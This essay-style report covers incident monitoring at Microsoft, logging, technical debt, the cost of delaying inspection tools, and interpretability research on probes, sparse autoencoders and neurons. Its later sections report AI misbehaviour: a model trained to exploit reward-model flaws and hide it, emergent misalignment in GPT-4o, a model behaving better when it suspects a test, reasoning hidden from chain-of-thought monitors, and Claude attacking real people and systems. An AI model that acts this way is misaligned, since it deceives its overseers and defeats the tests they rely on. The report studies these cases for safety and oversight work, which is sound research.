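After a serious incident, Microsoft staff write a postmortem and list the repairs needed. Ganatra and colleagues searched the lists from 2022 and found 973 completed repairs that seemed to concern monitoring. They labelled 200 by hand and had GPT-3.5 label the rest. The model had agreed with human labels only 73% of the time in a trial, so they checked 400 of its labels. They then dropped 21 unclear cases from the 600 repairs they had labelled or checked, which left 579.

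The repairs followed incidents that monitors had not caught early. Either people reported the incident, or a monitor raised an alert only after significant damage. In the table, a signal is a measurement that a monitor reads, such as the number of failed requests per minute.

| Problem | Share of repairs | Share of these incidents that became outages |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor, although the signal existed | 40.4% | 25.8% |
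| Missing or unsuitable signal | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Wrong alerting logic, such as a threshold set too high | 12.8% | 41.3% |
| Monitor that covered too little | 10.0% | 34.8% |
| Poor documentation and other problems | 6.4% | 42.5% |
| Bug in the monitor's configuration | 5.9% | 26.7% |

(The remaining 6.4% turned out to have nothing to do with monitoring.)

In the largest group of cases, the service was already recording the right numbers, but nobody had set an alert on them. About 29% of the monitors that teams then added were basic health checks, such as availability and response time, which an engineer could have thought of before launch. Another 45% watched for behaviour specific to one service, which is much harder to foresee. Ganatra and colleagues conclude that teams often do not know what to monitor.

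Teams also missed chances to learn from each other. After one service lost its connection to a database, its team added a monitor for failed connections. A second service, which shared more than 40% of the first one's dependencies, had no such monitor, so a person had to notice when it later had database timeouts. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 2025 when it left a compiler bug in one Claude model for eight days after fixing it in another.

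Incidents with a faulty alerting rule became outages more often than incidents with no monitor, but the reason is unclear. A bad monitor may make staff overconfident, or teams may put more monitors on the services where a failure does the most damage. In many of the outages, more monitors would not have helped, because one had already raised a less severe alert and the engineer on call, who had no instructions explaining it, did nothing.

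### How much sooner monitors detect a fault

Incidents that customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those that monitors reported, and incidents that engineers reported took about 10 times as long. These averages exclude the most extreme 10% of cases. Customer-reported incidents also took about 3.75 times as long to mitigate.

Adding a monitor would probably not cut detection time to a tenth, though. Monitors tend to catch faults that are easy to measure, such as a server that stops responding, so the faults that customers find are likely to be subtler and would take longer to detect by any method. Comparing only the missed incidents avoids some of this problem. Detection took longest where the monitor or signal did not exist, and less time where a monitor existed but was flawed.

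The 40% figure is a share of repairs after missed incidents, not of all incidents. Monitors detected 96.7% of all the incidents that Microsoft recorded at these services. That number may overstate how well the monitors worked, since it includes alerts that nobody investigated. At a few services, staff investigated less than 10% of the alerts from each of more than half the monitors. Still, late monitoring at Microsoft seems to affect a small minority of incidents, some of them very damaging. About 27% of the missed incidents led to outages.

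Microsoft's teams gave high priority to more than half the repairs for missing monitors, while repairs for missing signals more often had medium priority. Ganatra and colleagues suggest this is because adding a signal can require significant changes to the service's code, which a team may not be able to make immediately. Missing signals also led to outages least often, which may be another reason.

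At services with a formal performance agreement, a smaller share of repairs addressed missing monitors, but larger shares addressed missing signals and monitors that covered too little. When one kind of problem becomes rarer, the others make up a larger share of repairs even if they are no more common. The agreements may have prompted teams to set up monitors without making the monitors any worse.

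### Microsoft's generative AI services

Ganatra and colleagues studied all kinds of cloud service. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's generative AI services with its other services, using data from June 2020 to February 2024. The generative AI services include the one that gives customers access to OpenAI's models.

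| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (Microsoft did not disclose the unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The AI services did worse on both missed faults and false alarms, so badly placed thresholds alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Their monitors were probably measuring the wrong things. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from those used for other kinds of service. Such monitors might detect a slow or failed response, but users were often the ones who reported "invalid inference", where the service runs but the model's output is wrong. Invalid inference made up 14.5% of the serious AI incidents that the researchers classified.

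The services were also new. Almost 46% were still in development or preview, and incidents had increased nearly tenfold after GPT-4 came out, so some of the gap may reflect fast growth and immature products. Comparing AI services with other services of the same age would help separate these explanations. Microsoft may also have improved its monitors since early 2024.

The 13.7% for other services is about four times the share in Ganatra and colleagues' data, where 3.3% of incidents came from a source other than a monitor. The way researchers select incidents evidently strongly affects these shares, so I would trust comparisons within each study more than comparisons between them.

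Engineers sometimes restored the service after an AI incident without first correcting the cause. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes changed code, partly because staff under time pressure prefer quick measures such as going back to the previous version. These measures end the harm to users, but someone still has to work out what happened, usually from the logs.

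### What the logs leave out

*Be Conservative* (Yuan, Park and colleagues, 2012) examined a random sample of 250 reported failures from five large, widely used software systems. In more than half the cases, the existing log contained too little information for a good diagnosis.

Most of the failures that left no useful log message involved one of a few common error patterns. For example, a program calls the operating system, receives an error code, and does not log it. Developers could have logged these errors without predicting the particular failure. Yuan and colleagues built Errlog, a tool that automatically adds the missing log messages to a program's source code. The extra logging slowed the software by 1.4%, and in a controlled user study it cut diagnosis time by 60.7%.

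This is good evidence that general records that take few resources to keep can help with problems nobody foresaw. But the evidence is about diagnosing failures, not detecting them, because somebody had already reported every failure in the sample. Ordinary programs also produce error codes when something goes wrong, while a language model that gives bad advice usually produces no error.

The closest equivalent for an AI service might be a log of basic facts about each request, like the one that could have helped Anthropic in 2025. Engineers could use it to investigate many faults, whereas an activation classifier is built to detect one kind of behaviour.

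For an AI developer that spends \$10 billion a year on compute, a 1.4% slowdown would cost \$140 million a year. Logging a few facts about each request should cost much less, because it adds almost nothing to the arithmetic on the GPUs.

### Technical debt that nobody notices

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in 1992, comparing the extra work it causes to interest on a loan. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued from their experience at Google that machine learning systems build up this debt especially easily. Such systems are fairly fast and cheap to develop and deploy, but difficult and expensive to maintain.

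Some of the debt they describe would make inspection harder to add later. A mature system might contain at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data into and out of general-purpose packages. This "glue code" tends to tie the system to the peculiarities of one package. A developer that wanted to copy activations from such a system might have to change the package, the glue code or both, much as Goodfire changed its inference server.

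Monitors can also accumulate technical debt. Engineers often set a decision threshold by hand, and it may no longer be right after the model trains on new data. A company that builds its monitors early therefore has to keep adjusting them, which is an argument for waiting.

Sculley and colleagues nonetheless call live monitoring critical for reliability, and say the key question is what to monitor. They suggest checking whether a system's predictions match what actually happens, limiting its actions, and monitoring the sources of its data. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost \$465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. A limit on trading might have stopped the losses much sooner. A follow-up paper, *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), draws on Google's experience to list 28 tests and monitoring needs. It notes that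 specific tests are hard to write because nobody can fully specify a model's behaviour in advance.

These papers draw on experience and do not measure the effects of technical debt. Sculley and colleagues admit that the concept provides no strict metric, and warn that a team may accumulate debt while still moving quickly.

*Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (Jaspan and Green, 2023) describes a quarterly survey that has asked Google's engineers since 2018 how much technical debt hinders them. The researchers sorted the answers into ten categories and tried to detect three of them using 117 measures from the company's engineering records, such as the number of unfinished tasks noted in the code. Simple statistical models explained less than 1% of the variation in engineers' answers. A more flexible model was right more than 80% of the time when it predicted debt, but it found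 only 10 to 25% of the cases that engineers had reported.

Jaspan and Green suggest that such measures may fail because engineers identify debt by comparing a system with a better one they can imagine. Code in an old version of a programming language, for instance, becomes debt only when people want to use the new version. Similarly, an inference server without hooks causes no trouble until someone wants to read activations.

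In the latest survey, the category covering the release process and the monitoring of live services ranked last of ten. Google may have good monitoring. But the survey asked engineers what had slowed them down, and a missing monitor doesn't slow anyone down until there is an incident that someone should have caught earlier. If AI companies rely on engineers' complaints to decide which technical debt to fix, they will probably add missing monitors late.

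Deliberate effort can reduce technical debt. After Google introduced training, tools and a system for managing debt, the share of engineers who felt at least moderately hindered by it fell substantially, the largest change in five years of the survey. Google had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

### Does a late fix cost more?

Software engineers have long warned that a mistake becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it goes uncorrected. Textbooks often illustrate this with a chart from Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, in which the cost of a fix in large projects rises about a hundredfold before delivery. If something similar applied to inspection tools, developers would have a strong reason to build them early.

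In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced citations for the warning and found that nearly all led back to Boehm's book or related work. They then tested the warning on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their time and the defects they found. The data included the project phases in which developers introduced and removed each defect.

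| Phase that introduced the defect | Median time to fix when found early | Median time to fix when found late | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes, requirements review | 24 minutes, unit test | 3.0 |
| Requirements | 13 minutes, requirements review | 24 minutes, system test | 1.8 |
| Design | 11 minutes, design review | 14 minutes, acceptance test | 1.3 |
| Coding | 10 minutes, code review | 16 minutes, acceptance test | 1.6 |

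Only the increase for planning defects was statistically significant, and a threefold increase is far smaller than a hundredfold one. Some defects took less time to fix when developers found them later. Menzies and colleagues conclude that the effect is not a general law, although it may still hold in very large or complex systems. They suggest that modern tools and methods may have reduced it.

The study does not rule out that fixes take longer when delayed. Most of the late fixes in the table took somewhat longer, and the researchers' test ignored differences below a minimum size. The data therefore fit a modest increase in fix time about as well as no increase.

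The projects were also small, with a median of six people working for 61 days. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method that emphasises early reviews, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. The data stop before delivery, so they exclude faults that customers found. A frontier AI developer with thousands of GPUs and a live service could easily have higher costs.

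Even so, the study gives reason to doubt the claim that adding inspection late must be ruinously expensive. Anyone who makes that claim about an AI system needs evidence from similar systems.

### Late fixes and missing records

Menzies and colleagues measured the time developers spent finding and correcting defects. A team can usually still fix a defect later, though it may take more work, because a fix only has to change how the software behaves from then on. Monitoring added late, however, can miss events that have already happened. Adding a counter of misrouted requests in September may take no more work than adding it in August, but the counter will not include August's requests.

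The study of late fixes was possible only because developers had kept records as they worked, which took less than 3% of their time. Menzies and colleagues could not check many of the older claims because the original data were no longer available.

AI developers can recompute activations from stored weights and text, but OpenAI could not recover all the details lost when its audit log failed.

This makes me doubt Microsoft's order of priorities. Teams can write a new alert at any time and run it over old measurements, but until they add a missing signal, they lose more data every day. That is a reason to add signals before alerts. This has limits, because records take up storage and some contain private information that a company should not keep just in case.

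### When waiting pays

A company that delays a tool can use the money for something else in the meantime, but it risks an incident that the tool would have caught. Let $C$ be the cost of building the tool now, and $k$ the cost of building it later as a multiple of $C$. If the company can earn a return of $r$ per month on its money, waiting $m$ months pays when

$$C\left(1-\frac{k}{(1+r)^m}\right) > p \times m \times s \times L$$

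The left side is the saving from delay. On the right, $p$ is the chance of a serious incident each month, $s$ is the share of incidents the tool would catch in time, and $L$ is the loss avoided by catching one.

As an illustration, suppose the tool costs \$2 million now and the same in a year ($k=1$), money earns 1% a month, and the chance of an incident is 2% a month. None of these numbers comes from a real company. The saving from waiting a year is

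$$2{,}000{,}000 \times \left(1-\frac{1}{1.01^{12}}\right) \approx 225{,}000$$

dollars. If the tool would catch 30% of incidents, the expected loss from waiting is $0.02 \times 12 \times 0.3 = 0.072$ times $L$. Waiting therefore pays if the loss in each incident is below about \$3.1 million. If the tool would catch only 2%, waiting pays for losses of up to about \$47 million.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

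| Assumption | Saving from waiting a year | Waiting pays below this loss, if the tool catches 30% | Waiting pays below this loss, if the tool catches 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cost later | \$225,000 | \$3.1 million | \$47 million |
| Half the cost later | \$1.1 million | \$15 million | \$232 million |
| 13% higher cost later | None | Never | Never |
| Same cost later, and \$50,000 a month in upkeep if built now | \$825,000 | \$11 million | \$172 million |

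The result is very sensitive to $k$. If money earns 1% a month, a 13% rise in cost cancels the whole benefit of waiting a year. An increase of 30%, like the one for design defects in Menzies and colleagues' data, would therefore be enough to make delay a mistake, even if the old warning of a hundredfold increase is wrong.

For AI inspection tools, however, $k$ may be below 1. In 2022, a developer who wanted to copy activations from a fast inference server had to write much of the code, but by 2026 vLLM had a built-in capture feature. A company that expected such progress had a reasonable case for waiting. The chance that it would never need the tool further lowers the expected cost of building it later.

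The size of the loss matters as much. At \$2 per GPU-hour, the training that Hugging Face abandoned because of SmolLM3's bug cost about \$40,000, far too little to justify a \$2 million tool under these assumptions. A loss as large as Knight Capital's would justify building the tool immediately in every row of the table. Most companies could not estimate $p$ or $s$ with much confidence, so two reasonable managers could use the same formula and reach opposite decisions.

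The formula also leaves out the value of records the company doesn't make while it waits. Suppose \$200,000 of the \$2 million would pay for logging and the other \$1.8 million for tools to analyse the logs. If costs stay the same, delaying the analysis tools by a year saves about \$203,000, but delaying the logging saves only about \$22,500, plus a year's storage and upkeep. The company could then sensibly start logging now and build the analysis tools later.

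## Doubts about whether internal inspection pays

The formula for when waiting pays includes the share of incidents that a tool would catch in time, which nobody can measure before building the tool. Developers can easily overestimate this share by counting incidents that cheaper tests would catch anyway. They can already question the model, read its reasoning and search its training data, so the tool adds value only by catching what those tests miss. If a tool would catch 30% of incidents, but cheaper tests would catch nine-tenths of those, the useful share is 3%. In the earlier example with equal costs, waiting a year would then pay unless catching an incident saved more than about \$31 million, ten times the original threshold.

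This is the strongest reason to wait, and some of the best evidence for it comes from researchers who had already built the tools.

### Google DeepMind tests its own autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team released the first Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders in 2024. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team reported on whether such autoencoders were useful for a practical task. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help detect deception, these autoencoders should already make something possible that wasn't before.

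The task was to recognise prompts in which a user asks for harmful help, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The team expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage because a classifier that reads a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training examples than one that reads raw activations.

The 4,046 training examples came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions. The team added jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) to some of the harmful requests. It also made prompts that looked harmful but weren't, such as ones that asked only how many words a harmful request contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and ways of making harmless prompts look harmful. Every detector read layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter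 Gemma 2 chat model.

The researchers measured the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. An ordinary linear probe reached 1.0 on the training examples and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

The autoencoders did worse. No single feature could properly separate even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features separated them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. With the original Gemma Scope autoencoders, this lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoders were losing information needed for detection.

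Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two training sets seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws before training the final detectors, so the linear probe benefited from the autoencoders too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could also reveal such flaws. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

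These findings seem to conflict with those of Anthropic researchers, who found that features slightly outperformed linear probes at detecting biology-related misuse. They took each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage, as Tillman and Mossing did at OpenAI. Smith and colleagues found that this helped only slightly on their task. They suggest that Gemma had already gathered the relevant information at the end of the user's prompt. The best method may therefore depend on how the evidence is spread through the text.

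Marks, who worked on Anthropic's search for a hidden objective, disputed what the DeepMind experiment showed. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than the linear probe, because a detector that relies on a few clear concepts need not generalise better than one that uses all the available information. He also does not count a linear probe as interpretability when nobody examines the direction it finds. But both detectors inspect a model's internal state and need the same hook. The linear probe's near-perfect score is therefore a reason for developers to build the hook, even if DeepMind's result makes them hesitate over an expensive set of features.

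*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later raised a more basic doubt by testing four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variance. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65%, but a figure of that size is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. Real activations may be easier or harder for autoencoders than the artificial data.

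In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that autoencoders may be poor at acting on a concept someone has already chosen, such as harmful intent, but still very good at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The question-mark feature is consistent with their argument.

### A change of aims at DeepMind

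Smith and colleagues announced that the team would give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They did not abandon the tools, however, and Google DeepMind released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

By December 2025 the change was broader. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe their team's move from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on problems that could stop advanced AI from going well. The team now measures progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. They advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its chain of thought or training a probe, and designing new ones only if those fail. They still recommend some curiosity-driven research, with a time limit and a test task at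 the end.

Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, had once hoped for a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote that this vision, Nanda's most ambitious, was "probably dead".

A developer that follows this advice can put off the elaborate tools, but it needs hooks early. Two of the simple methods on the list, probing and steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs), require access to activations, so the developer cannot put off all spending until a simple method fails.

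### Amodei's case for investing now

In an essay published a month after DeepMind's negative results, Amodei argues that inspecting models' internal state is urgent. Training could produce a model that deceives people, and a deceptive model's behaviour is unreliable evidence about its intentions. He compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Inspecting the model would give developers a second source of evidence.

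The essay argues against waiting because the research takes so long. Amodei bet that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, like an MRI scan in medicine. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, a company that waits for proof that interpretability works will not have it when it is most needed.

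The same dates count against the argument, since even a company that started immediately would probably finish too late. Amodei answers that partial progress helps, because every advance lets developers diagnose more problems. DeepMind tested for this kind of partial progress on one task and found that the simpler tool did better.

Amodei also set a nearer target, which was for Anthropic to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. By April 2025 Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

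Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work, but over the past year moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of the team's recent effort has gone into investigating why Claude misbehaved, including in cases where it attacked real people and systems. The need for so much investigation after the event suggests that Anthropic has not reached its 2027 goal, and Lindsey does not say that it has.

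Lindsey's reasons for the change nonetheless support Amodei's call for urgency. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cheap tests that read text may therefore miss more in future, which would make tools that read activations useful in a larger share of cases.

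### What inspection added in three cases

In early 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective that it had deliberately given a model. It trained the model on documents describing flaws in the systems that score AI answers, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned the general objective of getting high scores from these systems, exploited flaws it had seen only in the documents, and avoided admitting this when asked.

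Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what Anthropic had done. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the exercise doesn't show how much each helped. Amodei presents it as practical experience in using interpretability to find faults, but Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, had proved a good alternative to autoencoders in this experiment. He concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised. Developers always have access to their own training data, so the relevant comparison for deciding what to build is between interpretability and searching that data.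 The result might be different if the objective arose without any documents describing it.

Researchers outside OpenAI found, by asking GPT-4o questions, that training it on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In a study published in June 2025, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after such training, and found that several features had become more active. The most important, which OpenAI called a "toxic persona" feature, normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better.

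Questions alone were therefore enough to detect the fault. Repairing it did not require internal access either, since further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model. Inspection provided an explanation and, in some models, an earlier warning, because the feature was more active than usual before OpenAI's standard questions produced any misaligned answers. Such a warning could be valuable if it works for faults nobody has studied in advance, but OpenAI identified the feature by comparing models it already knew to be good or bad.

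In the third case, developers used activations to do something that would have been hard to do with text. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and tests are misleading if a model behaves well only during them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reports that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Anyone reading the transcripts could count those remarks, but not tell how the model would have behaved without the suspicion.

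Anthropic tried to find out by steering. In the simplest version of the method, researchers find the direction from the difference between average activations on text that suggests a test and on text that suggests ordinary use:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{test}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

To steer a model, a hook replaces each activation vector $x$ with $x - \alpha v$ as the model runs, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When Anthropic weakened a model's internal signs of test awareness, misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests, although the model still compared well with its predecessors. Its good behaviour therefore seemed to depend partly on recognising the test. Steering can disturb other things in a model, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Without internal access, the main alternative is to build more realistic tests,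 which can reduce the model's suspicion that it is being tested but cannot remove it from an existing transcript.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses this work as an example of the approach he now favours, because simple steering worked better than more complex methods. For the experiment, Anthropic needed a hook into the model and some contrasting text, but not a dictionary of millions of features.

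Concern about what models do not write down has grown since then. The 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 reports the finding about unwritten problem-solving, and Lindsey says the team's current priorities include monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. If a model suspects it is being tested but does not write this down, counting remarks in the transcript will miss the suspicion.

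### Neurons come back

A company might also wait because today's tools could soon be obsolete. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders after concluding that individual neurons were too confusing to study. In 2023 Anthropic had a person score how interpretable the neurons of a small language model were, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. That year OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

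In 2026 several groups reported that neurons are much easier to understand than this. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers could trace a model's computation using about as few neurons as autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

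Cammarata helped find the original evidence against neurons and now thinks he misread it. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports his new explanation that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Other neurons seem to come to detect related things as they grow. One that began by detecting the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair.

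He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided firmer measurements from another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the model's experts to zero on each pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a passage would activate a neuron and was 95% accurate, although the comparison passages were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out.

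Anthropic's evidence addresses the slightly different question of how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same moment. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that this happened in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. Judged by the text that activates it, the neuron seems to represent unrelated concepts, but it adds the same name each time.

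Some researchers doubt the larger claim. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's estimate could be right even if most neurons have one main function, because a list of those functions does not explain how the neurons work together.

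Scale may also be a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to follow one token, so researchers would have to use AI to read them or find a way to group the neurons.

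Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, without an autoencoder, in models that had received extra training, including models with the kind of broad misalignment OpenAI had studied.

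### What survives a change of method

If neurons turn out to be good enough, developers will have much less reason to train large feature dictionaries. Even if neurons fall short, a dictionary soon goes out of date. It fits one model's activations, so the developer has to retrain or adapt it for the next model, and leading developers now release new models every few months.

Methods for reading activations also change quickly. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic introduced the J-lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the concepts they represent. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had announced a better version in *Circuits Updates*. Researchers can substitute it directly for the original with very little effort, since both versions read activations from the same places.

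| Investment | Use for the neuron methods of 2026 | What could make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Read and alter neurons as well as the residual stream | A new model design or inference server |
| Capture code | Works after a change of capture point | A new model design or inference server |
| Checkpoints | Show how a neuron's job changes in training | Little, while the developer can still run them |
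| Stored text and labelled examples | Can go through any later model | New kinds of use or attack |
| Stored residual-stream activations | Contain no neuron activations | A new model, or a method that reads other points |
| Large feature dictionary | Optional | A new model, or a better way to find features |

The change has made checkpoints more valuable. Cammarata's account of how neurons develop related functions depends on observing them during training, which he says he had not done when he first studied them. He could retrain an old image model to check the idea, but a company that deleted a frontier language model's checkpoints could not afford to retrain it.

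Goodfire's 33 terabytes of data from Kimi K2 Thinking contain only the residual stream at one layer. A researcher who wants neuron activations would have to run the text again, but could reuse the code that labels each row with its document and token. Saving every active neuron for those 3 billion tokens would take about 5.9 petabytes, though the new findings might reduce this. inneratom-ai calculated that the model Goodfire tested needs about 12% of its active neurons to stay within the 2.9% limit. If the same were true of Kimi K2, saving the strongest 12% of activations would take about 1.4 petabytes, with two bytes for each value and two more to identify the neuron.

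The risk of obsolescence is therefore a good reason to delay building a large feature dictionary until developers have a question that simpler methods cannot answer. It is a weak reason to delay adding hooks, because all three of the 2025 experiments needed access to activations, and so do the neuron methods that may replace autoencoders.

A developer that has hooks can also find out with little effort whether inspecting its own models would add anything. DeepMind needed only about 4,000 labelled prompts to train a nearly perfect linear probe for harmful intent. A developer could train and test a similar probe for a fault it cares about, ask a language model to judge the same examples from the text alone, and count the cases that only the probe catches.

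## Budgets, staff and outside demands

Even if a hook takes little code, a manager has to give an engineer time to write it, find GPUs to run it on and assign someone to maintain it. Four common explanations for delay concern these decisions: other projects get compute ahead of safety work, few engineers understand both large systems and interpretability, nobody is responsible for tools that many teams share, and secrecy keeps outsiders from building or using the tools. The documented cases support some of these explanations much better than others.

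### Compute and the Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. The company publicly promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month, when it had about 25 remaining members.

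OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised 20% of the company's computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

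OpenAI had not told the team how it would count the 20% it had pledged. One source said it could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team only 1% by May 2024 and still been on schedule, so the pledge was nearly impossible to check even before OpenAI disbanded the team.

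OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Leike had complained that safety had taken second place to products and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, had already replied publicly, thanking Leike and writing that the company's safety work had to keep improving as more came to depend on each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about controlling future ones.

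Most of the sources said the compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman. One said it had existed from the start. With Sutskever gone, the team had nobody with enough influence to win arguments over compute, which suggests that how much it received depended partly on who asked.

The team's remit was much wider than interpretability, though Sutskever and Leike did contribute to the sparse autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4's activations. The case is good evidence that competition for compute can hold back ambitious safety research. It is weaker evidence about basic inspection tools, because a linear probe or a log of request lengths needs almost no compute. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope, by contrast, needed more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, and a research team would have to compete for that much.

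The leading developers have not published 2025 or 2026 safety budgets that would show whether the competition has eased. OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers is a different quantity from the 2023 pledge.

### Engineers who know both fields

Goodfire's choice of where to copy Kimi K2 Thinking's activations shows why it matters to combine interpretability and systems engineering skills. An interpretability researcher who did not know where the GPUs combine their results might have written a lot of unnecessary code to gather the parts, and a systems engineer who did not know which activations an autoencoder needs might have saved the wrong ones. Goodfire describes research and infrastructure as separate pillars of its work and invites applications from people drawn to either, so it evidently expects to combine these skills in a team more often than to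 find them in one person.

Investors have put a high price on such teams. Goodfire raised \$50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and \$150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of \$1.25 billion. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than \$5 billion, more than four times the February valuation, and that Goodfire turned it down. That price would have covered software and customers as well as staff.

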